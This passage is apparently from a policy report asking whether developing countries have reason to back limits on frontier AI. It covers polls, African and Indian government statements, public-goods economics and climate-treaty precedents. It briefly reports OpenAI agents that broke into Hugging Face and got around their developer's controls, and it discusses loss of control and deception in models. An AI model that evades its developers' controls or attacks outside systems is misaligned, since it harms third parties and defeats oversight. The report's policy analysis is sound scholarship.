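Online surveys find more enthusiasm. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a 47-country study with the accounting firm KPMG, reports that half of people in emerging economies think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. People in these economies also trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, even after the researchers allowed for age and education. However, the study counts China as an emerging economy.

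*Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that more than 80 percent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and that over 80 percent of employees surveyed in India, Nigeria and Egypt use AI at work. The Indian figure is much higher than the 14 percent of people in India who had heard a lot about AI, in part because most Indian workers have informal jobs and a survey of employees misses them. Ipsos, the polling company behind the Southeast Asian figures, warns that its samples in several poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

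The bias probably makes people look more optimistic than they are, because Pew found that people who have less education or use the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned. Enthusiasm and worry can also grow together. In the Ipsos surveys that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles, the share of people who say AI makes them nervous rose most sharply in India.

None of these questions tests the weighing premise. A parent who hopes an AI tutor will help her children may also want nobody to build superintelligence, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let her keep the tutor. Someone who is "concerned" may be thinking only of jobs. In the Melbourne study, 70 percent of people wanted AI regulation, but they could have meant privacy rules.

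A June 2026 poll by the British firm Public First came closer. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was among the most common fears, and that many people described AI that "takes control." Yet Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The finding about loss of control combines answers from all 15 countries, eight of which are rich, so it does not show how many Nigerians share the fear.

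Pollsters rarely ask about the worst outcomes. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalog of surveys, lists 13 questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe and 12 about superintelligence and loss of control. Each group covers ten countries. Average agreement was 49 percent for catastrophe and 62 percent for loss of control, though averages across differently worded questions do not mean much. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of people in a late-developing country whether they would accept slower AI progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

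### What governments say and write

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, July 2026) is the fullest evidence on what African governments say about the risk. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and rated it by hand, because the collection was too small and varied for statistical methods.

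All 13 national strategies rated high for their emphasis on development, but their attention to safety varied. Nigeria and Morocco rated high on safety, while Egypt, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania rated low. Leaders' statements did not always match their countries' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety, but the country's speeches and statements rated low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

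Even a high rating has little to do with catastrophe, because governments that discussed safety wrote overwhelmingly about near-term harms from existing AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and cybercrime. They gave little attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call "structural" risks, which include concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

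That finding is awkward for defenders of the shared-exposure reply, but it also gives their critics little support. One of the main complaints against frontier limits concerns concentration of power, and most of these governments have written as little about that as about loss of control. Kenya is a partial exception, since its strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms.

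The study relies on national strategies, which are often aspirational, and most African states have none, so these 13 countries are the continent's most engaged. The ratings also reflect the judgment of two people who think governments should worry more about long-term risks. They thank attendees of a conference of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about human extinction from AI is common. But checking whether a document mentions loss of control is easier than rating its tone, so the main finding is probably sound.

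Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that safety is a luxury poor governments will find time for later. They think it is incomplete, partly because many AI harms are already happening. This is a good answer for election disinformation, but it cannot explain why loss of control is neglected, since that is not yet happening. Another of their explanations fits better. A deepfake has an identifiable victim, often a politician, and existing laws offer ways to respond, whereas a minister who worries about loss of control has no obvious law to pass.

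In February 2026, India's government hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, which had begun in Britain in 2023 with a focus on the dangers of frontier AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes how India moved the discussion from those dangers to using AI in farming, health care and education. The summit's declaration does not contain the word "safety," although one of the summit's working groups proposed a shared collection of safety tests for the Global South.

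### An African safety agenda

African researchers have given the risks more attention than their governments have. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes existential risk in its definition of AI safety and separates immediate risks from remote, potentially catastrophic ones. It accepts that frontier models pose risks everywhere, with unequal effects, but much of its detail concerns immediate harms, such as the altered audio clips that inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Only 26.8 percent of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

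They propose a five-point plan:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union

The five do not include a cap on training, and neither did the recommendations of Abungu, who co-wrote both papers. These researchers may not oppose one, since the plan lists things that Africans could do themselves, and no African government could cap training in California. Segun and colleagues also stress sovereignty, because foreign powers have repeatedly overridden African interests and because American and Chinese companies now supply much of the continent's computing. Huawei alone plans to invest $430 million in African data centers. People with these concerns would want to know who enforces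 a limit before they supported it.

### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing set off a debate in the Indian and African press. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) described the mood outside the West as hope that AI would let developing countries skip whole stages of technology.

Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption of AI and its consequences are more immediate concerns there. This is a good reason for India's government to focus its effort on adoption. It is a weaker reason to be indifferent to AI development in California, because the exposure premise is that a catastrophe could hurt people in India wherever the system was built.

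Srikanth Velamakanni, who heads the Indian technology industry's association, Nasscom, said that Indian companies would have five to ten years of work putting AI to use even if innovation stopped today, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). The remark supports the reply, perhaps unintentionally. If the estimate is right, a limit of a few years would harm those companies much less than it first appears. But the estimate covers business and leaves out patients waiting for a new medicine.

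Indians who want their country to build frontier AI would have to give up much more. Prabhu and Mathur (2026), in *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, want India to have its own chips, data centers and foundational models. But they see little value in coming second in that race, and suggest studying how the human brain learns so much from so few examples on about 20 watts of power. The draft treaty's curbs on algorithm research could close this route, even if a cap on computing power left it open.

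Other writers reject the warnings themselves. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, calls them "criti-hype," a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, a company that says its product could end humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is, and the warnings distract from harm that AI already does. Seymour notes that such claims have not hurt the valuation of Anthropic, which he puts at $965 billion. He also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that OpenAI's agents, when they broke into Hugging Face, did what their developers had set them up to do.

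The article appeared on the website Africa Is a Country, but Seymour is based in Britain, so it is poor evidence of African opinion. *Third World Resurgence*, published in Malaysia, has made a similar complaint about distraction.

Some parts of Seymour's argument are stronger than others. He is right that OpenAI had loosened its models' restrictions and given them hacking tasks. But the agents also got around the company's own controls, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they had real goals. A warning can be true even if a company profits from the publicity. Seymour accepts that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, are sincere.

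In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. They reported in 2025 that reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. People in Kenya or India might respond differently, and the experiments measured individual opinion, not how a small ministry divides its time.

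Some writers in Africa drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Ohemeng-Boamah, 2026), published in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*, argued that the Global South mostly consumes frontier models but may bear a disproportionate share of their risks, so poorer countries have "every reason to insist on a strong UN role." This is close to the shared-exposure reply, and it comes from the side the reply is meant to persuade. But Ohemeng-Boamah calls apocalyptic claims unproven, and the risks he lists are fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, disruption of work and automated decisions based on foreign assumptions. He uses exposure mainly to argue that poorer countries should want a role in making the rules, a role that defenders of frontier limits have often left for later.

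Others want the means to judge the danger for themselves. In *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, Rosman (2026), a professor of AI in Johannesburg, warns that governments badly underestimate how soon AI could automate mental work, and wants South Africa to build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems. *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), in Ghana's Business & Financial Times, calls for the same across the continent. The general technology press had also taken up extinction by then. In *Could AI threaten humanity?*, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans that question for the news site TechCabal.

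### Four explanations for low priority

Most of these governments rank catastrophe low in what they write, and several of the commentators put other concerns first. They may have weighed the risk and decided other things matter more. Or they may know too little about it, distrust the people who warn of it, or expect to have no influence over it. These explanations have very different consequences for the reply.

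If a government has studied the danger, worked out what its people would lose under a limit and decided against the limit, then the weighing premise is false for that country by its own standard. Defenders of the reply could still point out a factual mistake, or object that the government had treated a small probability as zero, but they could not substitute their own priorities. Such a decision would probably leave some trace, such as a study or a speech that describes the danger and explains why the government will accept it. Iluobe and Selvan found something closer to silence, which suggests that most of these African governments have not considered the question.

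India is more likely to have made a considered judgment. It joined the 2023 declaration in Britain on the risks of frontier AI, so its officials know the argument. But the missing word in the 2026 declaration is weak evidence of what they concluded. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement but signed India's, and if India wanted that signature, it had a diplomatic reason to avoid the word.

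Lack of information could plausibly explain the public's views, given how few Indians and Kenyans have heard much about AI. Defenders of the reply could then still claim that people would want frontier limits if they knew more. But more knowledge might not have this effect. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, finds that people who know more about AI are often more optimistic about it, although they can be more worried about particular risks. This kind of claim is also easy to abuse. Britain's free traders could have told List that he would agree with them if he understood economics better. Defenders of the reply should therefore say in advance what information ought to change people's minds, and accept the result if it does not.

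Surveys show distrust of both the major powers and their AI models. In the Pew survey, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Pew Research Center found that people generally preferred their own country to the United States or China. The National (2025) reported that people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States. In the Public First poll, 19 percent of people outside the United States did not trust American models, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, although most of them used the models anyway.

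People who distrust American warnings would find the reply hard to believe, even if it is true, without evidence from people at home, such as the evaluators Rosman wants. But distrust explains why people reject a warning they have heard, and most African strategies do not address the warning at all. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that technology companies encourage governments to be optimistic about adoption. If they are right, some governments may believe the industry's promises more readily than its warnings.

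The last explanation is that governments see no point in having a policy on something they cannot affect. Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and only one African country, Kenya, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. A government in this position could care a great deal about the outcome and still assign nobody to work on it. This explanation is compatible with the reply, but it strengthens the complaint that latecomers have no say in the rules.

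The African ratings allow a rough check on whether influence produces attention to safety. If it did, Kenya should stand out, because it belongs to the network. Kenya's strategy and speeches both rate fairly high on safety, but Morocco rates higher and is not a member.

A well-designed survey could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could ask a representative sample of people in Kenya or India whether they would wait five more years for better AI if waiting made a disaster that could kill everyone less likely. A random half would first receive a balanced briefing on the risk. If the briefing changed many answers, lack of information would be part of the explanation. The researchers could also tell some people that the briefing came from an American company and others that it came from scientists from their own country. A large difference between their answers would point to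 distrust. If neither the briefing nor its stated source made a difference and most people still refused to wait, that would be strong evidence of a considered judgment.

Officials are harder to study this way, because there are few of them and they have positions to defend. Interviewers could ask them in private how they would vote on a frontier limit if their country's vote decided it. An official who would vote yes, but whose ministry has no policy on the subject, probably expects to have no influence. One who would vote no and could give reasons would be better evidence against the weighing premise than any of the strategies and speeches so far.

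## Preventing AI catastrophe as a global public good

A government that would welcome a frontier limit may still do nothing to bring one about. Economists usually explain this kind of inaction as a public goods problem. A global public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from any country and that isn't used up when one country enjoys it. Because every country benefits whether or not it has contributed, each is tempted to let others provide the good.

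A lower risk of human extinction meets both parts of the definition of a public good. If American and Chinese companies became less likely to lose control of their systems, people in Malawi would be safer even if Malawi had contributed nothing, and their safety would not make people in Peru any less safe. Preventing an engineered pandemic is a public good in the same way. But once a pandemic has started, protection depends on vaccine doses and hospital beds, which run out and which their owners can withhold.

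Techniques that make AI safer are only partly public goods. If a company finds a way to detect deception in its models, others could use the method without using it up, but the company can keep it secret. Economists call this a club good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) therefore separates safety itself from the tools that produce it. Some of those tools, such as computing power and skilled researchers, are scarce and easy to withhold. Governments also have a motive to withhold safety research, because work that makes a model easier to inspect may help a rival build a stronger one.

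A secret safety technique still protects Malawians if the company that owns it uses it. But if a competitor without the technique builds a dangerous AI system, Malawians are harmed, and so is everyone in the country that kept the technique secret.

Prominent scientists had already called AI safety a global public good. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argued that states should recognize AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global.

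The scientists wanted states to register advanced models, report incidents and plan for emergencies together. Developers would have to make a convincing case that a highly capable model was safe before deploying it. States and philanthropists would pay for independent research into safety and ways to check the claims of developers and other states. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a version of the statement that sets the funding target at a third of AI research and development, while the IDAIS text has "a significant fraction." In the longer term, the scientists wanted a frontier limit, an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

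Their statement does not mention developing countries. Calling safety a public good establishes that these countries would benefit from it, but not that each has a reason to help provide it. That depends on how much difference that country's help would make.

### How countries' efforts combine

Suppose three countries put efforts of 1, 3 and 8 into some public good. If the efforts add up, as they do when countries cut pollution, the world gets 12. If only the best single effort counts, it gets 8. If the result depends on the weakest link, it gets 1. If the smallest contributor doubled its effort, the sum would rise by only 1 and the best effort would stay the same, but the weakest-link result would double.

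Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that voluntary effort falls short by less than usual when the weakest link decides the result, and by more when the best effort does. This is because a country that neglects a weakest-link good reduces its own benefit, while a country that expects someone else to make the best effort can wait. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

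Scott Barrett, also an economist, uses the same patterns in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and adds mutual restraint, in which states agree on what none of them should do. Barrett wrote in an earlier chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that one country will often supply a best-effort good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. For example, an American charity paid for research on both polio vaccines because Americans wanted them, and the rest of the world got the knowledge too. Weakest-link goods can also fail, even though countries have better incentives to supply them. Barrett's example is defense against bioterrorism. An attack anywhere endangers everyone, but each country gets only part of the benefit of preventing one, so it may prefer to stockpile vaccines for itself.

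AI safety combines several of these patterns. Safety research is mostly a best-effort good, since one laboratory's discovery could help every developer if the laboratory shared it. A limit on frontier AI is a case of mutual restraint, and it depends on the weakest link among the countries able to build such systems. If the United States stopped and China did not, most of the danger would remain.

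Some writers treat every country as a potential weakest link. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued in 2023 that a single badly governed country or company could undo the rules everywhere else. Blomquist and colleagues likewise suggest that every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI needs basic safety measures. This exaggerates the present danger from frontier training. Malawi, for example, has no frontier laboratory to regulate, and poor enforcement there would not create one.

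That could change as training comes to need less computing power. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders paused, a project with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, one with a hundredth in about four and a half, and one with a thousandth in six to seven.

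These times are rough because the estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power might need anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. A pause would probably slow the research that reduces the computing power needed for training, though AI that does such research could speed it up.

As more countries become able to build dangerous AI, it becomes more likely that at least one will fail to stop a dangerous project. Suppose each country has a 5 percent chance of letting one through over ten years, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then about 10 percent with two such countries and 64 percent with 20.

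### Whether the leaders would hold back

A late-developing country can benefit from the leaders' restraint only if the leaders have reasons to practice it. Carlsmith argues that their situation may be more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, hunters catch the stag if they all cooperate, but each is better off chasing a hare if the others desert.

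In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because winning gives it a lower risk and more power than losing. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

Whether that is enough to prevent a race depends on how much each side wants to win. If extinction has a value of 0 and a world led by one's own country has a value of 1, racing alone is worth 0.5, while mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world, in which neither side dominates. Restraint is better if the shared world is worth at least 56 percent as much as dominance. A government that put the risk at 3 percent with a race and 1 percent without one would be much harder to persuade, because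 the shared world would have to be worth at least 98 percent as much. Carlsmith's hopeful result therefore depends on leaders believing the risk is high, and he accepts that a government that dismisses it may race whatever others do.

Leaders who believe in the risk also need to know what the other side is doing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on years of work against money laundering to argue that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, that would oblige both to slow down. An inspection system would not catch everything, but it could make cheating risky and expensive enough that complying was the better choice.

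### What a country that builds nothing has to gain

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the position of a country like Malawi. The unit is 1 percent of a year's national income. A catastrophe would cost Malawi 1,000, or ten years' income. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if the leaders race and 2 percent if they hold back. Their restraint would cost Malawi 5, because its schools and clinics would wait longer for better models. A limit on Malawi itself would cost another 0.5 in inspections and lost business, and would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.001 percentage points.

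The table gives Malawi's expected loss in each case.

| | Malawi unrestricted | Malawi under a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders race | 50 | 50.49 |
| Leaders hold back | 25 | 25.49 |

Malawi gains a quarter of a year's income if the leaders show restraint, but showing restraint itself leaves it slightly worse off whatever the leaders do. The shared-exposure reply therefore gives Malawi a strong reason to want limits on companies in California but only a weak reason to accept limits at home. This matters because the ladder-pulling objection is mainly about limits on latecomers like Malawi.

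Malawi might still accept a limit to help secure an agreement among the leaders. It would lose 0.49 from its own limit and gain 25 from the leaders' restraint, so it would benefit from joining if that made their restraint at least two percentage points more likely. Malawi could hardly have that much influence alone, but the 55 members of the African Union might if they acted together.

Malawi would also have a reason to accept a limit once someone could do something dangerous on its territory. In this example, the limit is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.05 percentage points, 50 times as much as in the table. That is still a small reduction, so accepting a limit could become in Malawi's interest well before it became a leading AI power.

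The leaders' restraint could, however, make restraint more expensive for Malawi. Suppose a company that could no longer train its models at home offered to build a data center in Malawi, and the deal was worth 2 percent of a year's income. A limit would then cost Malawi 2.5 percent of a year's income, and it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points to pay for itself. A government could reasonably turn down the deal if it expected the project to add that much risk, but it would be giving up income for a benefit that went mostly to other countries.

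### Free riders and free drivers

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small parties often leave a public good to large ones. A large party gets enough of the benefit to find some effort worthwhile. A small party's contribution would hardly change the total, so it free rides on the large party's effort. The same reasoning applies to Malawi in the game, even if its government cares a great deal about the risk.

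Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the good to provide it even if it paid the whole cost. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could play this part in AI safety. This seems right for research. Jones's calculations imply that the United States could justify very large spending on safety by the benefit to its own citizens alone, and other countries could use the results if it published them. The suggestion works less well for restraint, because a country that stops alone gets little safety if its rival keeps going.

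Another economist, Martin Weitzman, described nearly the opposite of the free rider, who does too little because others will act. His "free driver" does too much because others bear part of the harm. His example was cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which might be so cheap that one country could do it alone. The country that wanted the most cooling would then set the temperature for everyone.

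A company that trains a dangerous system because it expects large profits is a free driver in this sense. The developer most willing to take the risk decides how much risk everyone faces. For now, nearly all the potential free drivers are in the United States and China. A late-developing country that asks them to stop is asking them not to harm it rather than to give it a gift, although economists can describe both as providing a public good.

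### Where four countries stand

Countries also differ in how much they would gain from a limit and what it would cost them. In 1994, the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta sorted countries by their vulnerability to environmental damage and the cost of preventing it, to explain which had pushed for environmental treaties and which had resisted.

The grid can be adapted to frontier limits, with an engineered pandemic as the hazard.

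| | Low cost of a limit | High cost of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | Bystander: Vanuatu | Dragger: United States |
| High vulnerability | Pusher: Malawi | Intermediate: India |

Malawi would lose little from a limit and could lose a great many people in a pandemic, so its interests make it a "pusher" for strict rules. Vanuatu would also lose little from a limit, but as a group of islands it has a better chance of keeping a virus out. The United States is vulnerable too, but it would get vaccines long before Malawi, and its companies would bear most of the cost of a limit, so it belongs among the "draggers" who resist strict rules.

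India is the hardest case because its COVID-19 losses suggest that it is highly vulnerable, but a limit could end its hopes of building frontier models. If a limit cost India 3 percent of a year's income and a catastrophe would cost it ten years' income, the limit would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. India might well support an agreement that restrained the leaders and left its own companies room to grow.

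If the hazard is extinction, every country belongs in the bottom row, where vulnerability is high. Vanuatu becomes a pusher, and the United States falls into the same category as India. An American government that took extinction seriously would have a strong interest in a limit despite the cost.

The grid leaves out power, and it predicts interests better than behavior. If it predicted behavior well, Africa's most vulnerable governments would be campaigning for frontier limits, but Iluobe and Selvan found that the ones with AI strategies rarely mention loss of control. The governments Sprinz and Vaahtoranta studied could point to measured damage, such as dying forests. Nobody can measure the damage from a catastrophe that has not happened, so a country may be vulnerable without its officials believing it.

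### What influence non-builders have

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, challenge the assumption that countries outside the AI race can do little about catastrophic risk. They argue that India, Brazil, Singapore and some coalitions could be "fairly consequential." (This report does not count Singapore as a late-developing country because it is rich.) They identify several sources of influence, some much stronger than others.

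Some of these countries could host supercomputers or cloud data centers that companies use for training. A host government can inspect a data center or set conditions for its use. But a company that dislikes the conditions can look for another host, so a host has the most power when neighboring countries set similar rules or when it has something rare to offer, such as plentiful cheap electricity.

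Workers in poorer countries also rate models' answers, and companies use the ratings to train the models in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could use this role to make dangerous AI less likely. This leverage has probably weakened since 2023. Companies can move the work across borders, and they now get much of their feedback from other AI models.

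Open models give late-developing countries a less welcome kind of influence. A developer in one of these countries could adapt a powerful open model into a more dangerous one. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a country that builds no frontier AI may already be a weak link for misuse, though not for frontier training. Its government has a stronger reason to regulate such adaptation than to accept a training cap, but the rules would have to cover what people do with existing models.

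Late-developing countries may have the most influence over international rules. Abungu and colleagues note that these countries have argued effectively that cutting carbon would hinder growth and that public health matters more than patents. They ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. That view is close to the ladder-pulling objection. If it spread, it could make a frontier limit harder to agree on and enforce, even if none of the countries that accepted it could build frontier AI.

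A country that can obstruct an agreement also has bargaining power. Barrett notes that when countries differ greatly, those that gain most from an agreement often have to offer side payments to the others. A government that expects such an offer has a reason to hide how much it wants the limit, so its public lack of interest may be partly tactical.

So far, most countries have had little part in making the rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations count which found that, of the seven most important international AI initiatives, seven rich states belonged to all and about a hundred states belonged to none. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports Eileen Donahoe's more hopeful view that countries without frontier AI can contribute through shared scientific work, including the International AI Safety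 Report. Such work can change what governments believe, but it does not oblige any company to stop.

### Whether limits would lower the risk

The game assumed that the leaders' restraint would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 2 percent. The effect premise needs an argument that restraint would lower the chance by some amount. Delay alone is not enough, because if researchers learned nothing during a pause, the same dangerous systems would arrive later.

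Carlsmith therefore wants any limit to allow safety research on real AI systems and to include a way to approve new systems once they are safe enough. He thinks a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of a pause to meet this threshold easily, because researchers would start with the easiest problems, but he is less sure about later decades.

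A limit could also move development elsewhere. Barrett describes how countries that cut pollution can push polluting industries abroad, increasing pollution there. Blomquist and colleagues call the AI version "regulatory flight." Chesterman warns that rules made too early can drive innovation to more permissive places, citing how the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions in 2001. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) concludes that individual countries struggle to constrain AI with their own rules, although none can escape its effects. It also argues that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. Many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, which have an interest in making this argument, but DeepSeek's success despite the controls supports it.

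The best reply is that frontier AI is harder to move than a stem-cell laboratory. It needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and the supply of those chips depends on a few companies, including the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. A coalition that included the United States, China and the chipmakers' governments could deny chips to a company that tried to relocate. A company could evade a limit in only one country much more easily.

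Better algorithms are harder to control than chips. If dangerous AI needed only a thousandth of the computing power after six or seven years, a cap that was safe at the start would be far too loose. The coalition could tighten the cap as algorithms improved, but the cap would then restrict more and more ordinary computing, and late-developing countries would feel the limit more each year. The coalition could restrict research instead, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would, but checking for forbidden research inside a rival country might require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself."

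A pause could make later progress more abrupt. If people kept making chips and finding better algorithms while large training runs were illegal, the first developers to resume could advance very quickly, and hospitals, banks and governments would have less time to adapt to each step. Letting developers advance in stages would reduce this danger, but someone would have to decide when each stage was safe.

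That decision could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve a new AI system without building one, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft that other people make. Carlsmith sees no neutral party that rival countries would all trust with their secrets. They might share everything in a single project, or one country might become strong enough to impose its rules on the rest. In these cases, Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions would concentrate power is a serious objection. A late-developing country could end up with a permanently lower place in the world and also face a new danger, since whoever ran the project could abuse it.

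Carlsmith shares this worry but answers that an unrestricted race could also concentrate power in the company or government that won it. Several independent bodies could share control of a limit, and the agreement could expire unless its members renewed it. These safeguards would help most if some of the bodies included countries outside the race. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, but that concern matters less to a government that trusts neither side.

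A limit can be worth trying even if it might fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent with no limit, 4 percent with a limit that works and 12 percent with one that fails. The limit lowers the overall risk if it has more than a 25 percent chance of working. But if failure raised the risk to 20 percent, for example by provoking a war over enforcement, it would need more than a 62.5 percent chance.

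Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use control of chips to keep anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress might defeat a pause of several decades. If he is right, the effect premise is fairly plausible for a limit of a few years that the United States and China both accept. The premise would need much better evidence for a limit in one country, or for one meant to last for decades.

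## What climate, ozone, pandemics and nuclear weapons show

Governments have negotiated over at least four other dangers that cross borders, and developing countries took part each time. If shared exposure gives a country a reason to want limits, there should be signs of it in what these countries demanded and what they signed. There are, but the cost of the limits and the terms on offer often mattered more. (China counted as a developing country in these talks, although it is not a late-developing country in AI.)

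### Climate change: the islands and India

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) negotiates for 39 island and low-lying countries. Together they produce well under 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, yet rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. Emission limits would cost them little by comparison, although higher fuel prices would hurt those that depend on shipping and tourism. The alliance and the 44 least developed countries jointly press for national plans that would keep warming to 1.5°C (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025).

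AOSIS has used the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive" since 2009, according to Climate Analytics' *Key Messages for Small Island Developing States* (2018). At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, Tuvalu proposed a binding treaty that would also have put obligations on large developing countries. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it, and developing countries were openly divided from then on.

At Paris in 2015, the islands' demands included a temperature goal "well below 1.5 degrees," a pathway for reaching it, a mechanism for loss and damage, and more than the $100 billion a year rich countries had already promised, according to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*. They got only part of this. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to "pursue efforts" toward 1.5°C. It has an article on loss and damage, but the islands had to accept an accompanying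 decision that the article gives no basis for liability or compensation. Each country sets its own targets, and nobody can force it to meet them.

The islands' pressure changed the goal more than it changed emissions. A draft text from the climate conference of November 2026, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), projects that warming will peak above 1.5°C. It puts warming at around 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans in full, down from more than 4°C in some projections made before Paris. Cheaper solar and wind power explains much of that improvement, so the islands' pressure can explain only part of it.

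The islands gave up liability at Paris, then pursued it in court. Pacific students proposed asking the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate, and Vanuatu's government took the idea to the United Nations, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. The General Assembly made the request in March 2023. In July 2025 the judges answered unanimously, in a non-binding opinion, that states have a legal duty to protect the climate and may owe reparations if they breach it. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025) reports that the judges treated 1.5°C as the main agreed goal and noted that even this much warming is not safe.

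India is also badly exposed to climate change, through heat waves, erratic monsoons and a long, crowded coast. But it gets about three-quarters of its electricity from coal, and the average Indian emits about a seventh as much carbon dioxide as the average American. A strict limit on emissions would restrict growth that India has not yet had. At the 2024 climate conference, India's delegation said that rich countries' past emissions had left the Global South "very little carbon space" and that India's growth "cannot be compromised." Its environment minister told the 2026 conference that fair access to the remaining carbon budget (the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given level) was non-negotiable, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India calls for Equity, Climate Justice at UN Climate Conference COP31* (2026).

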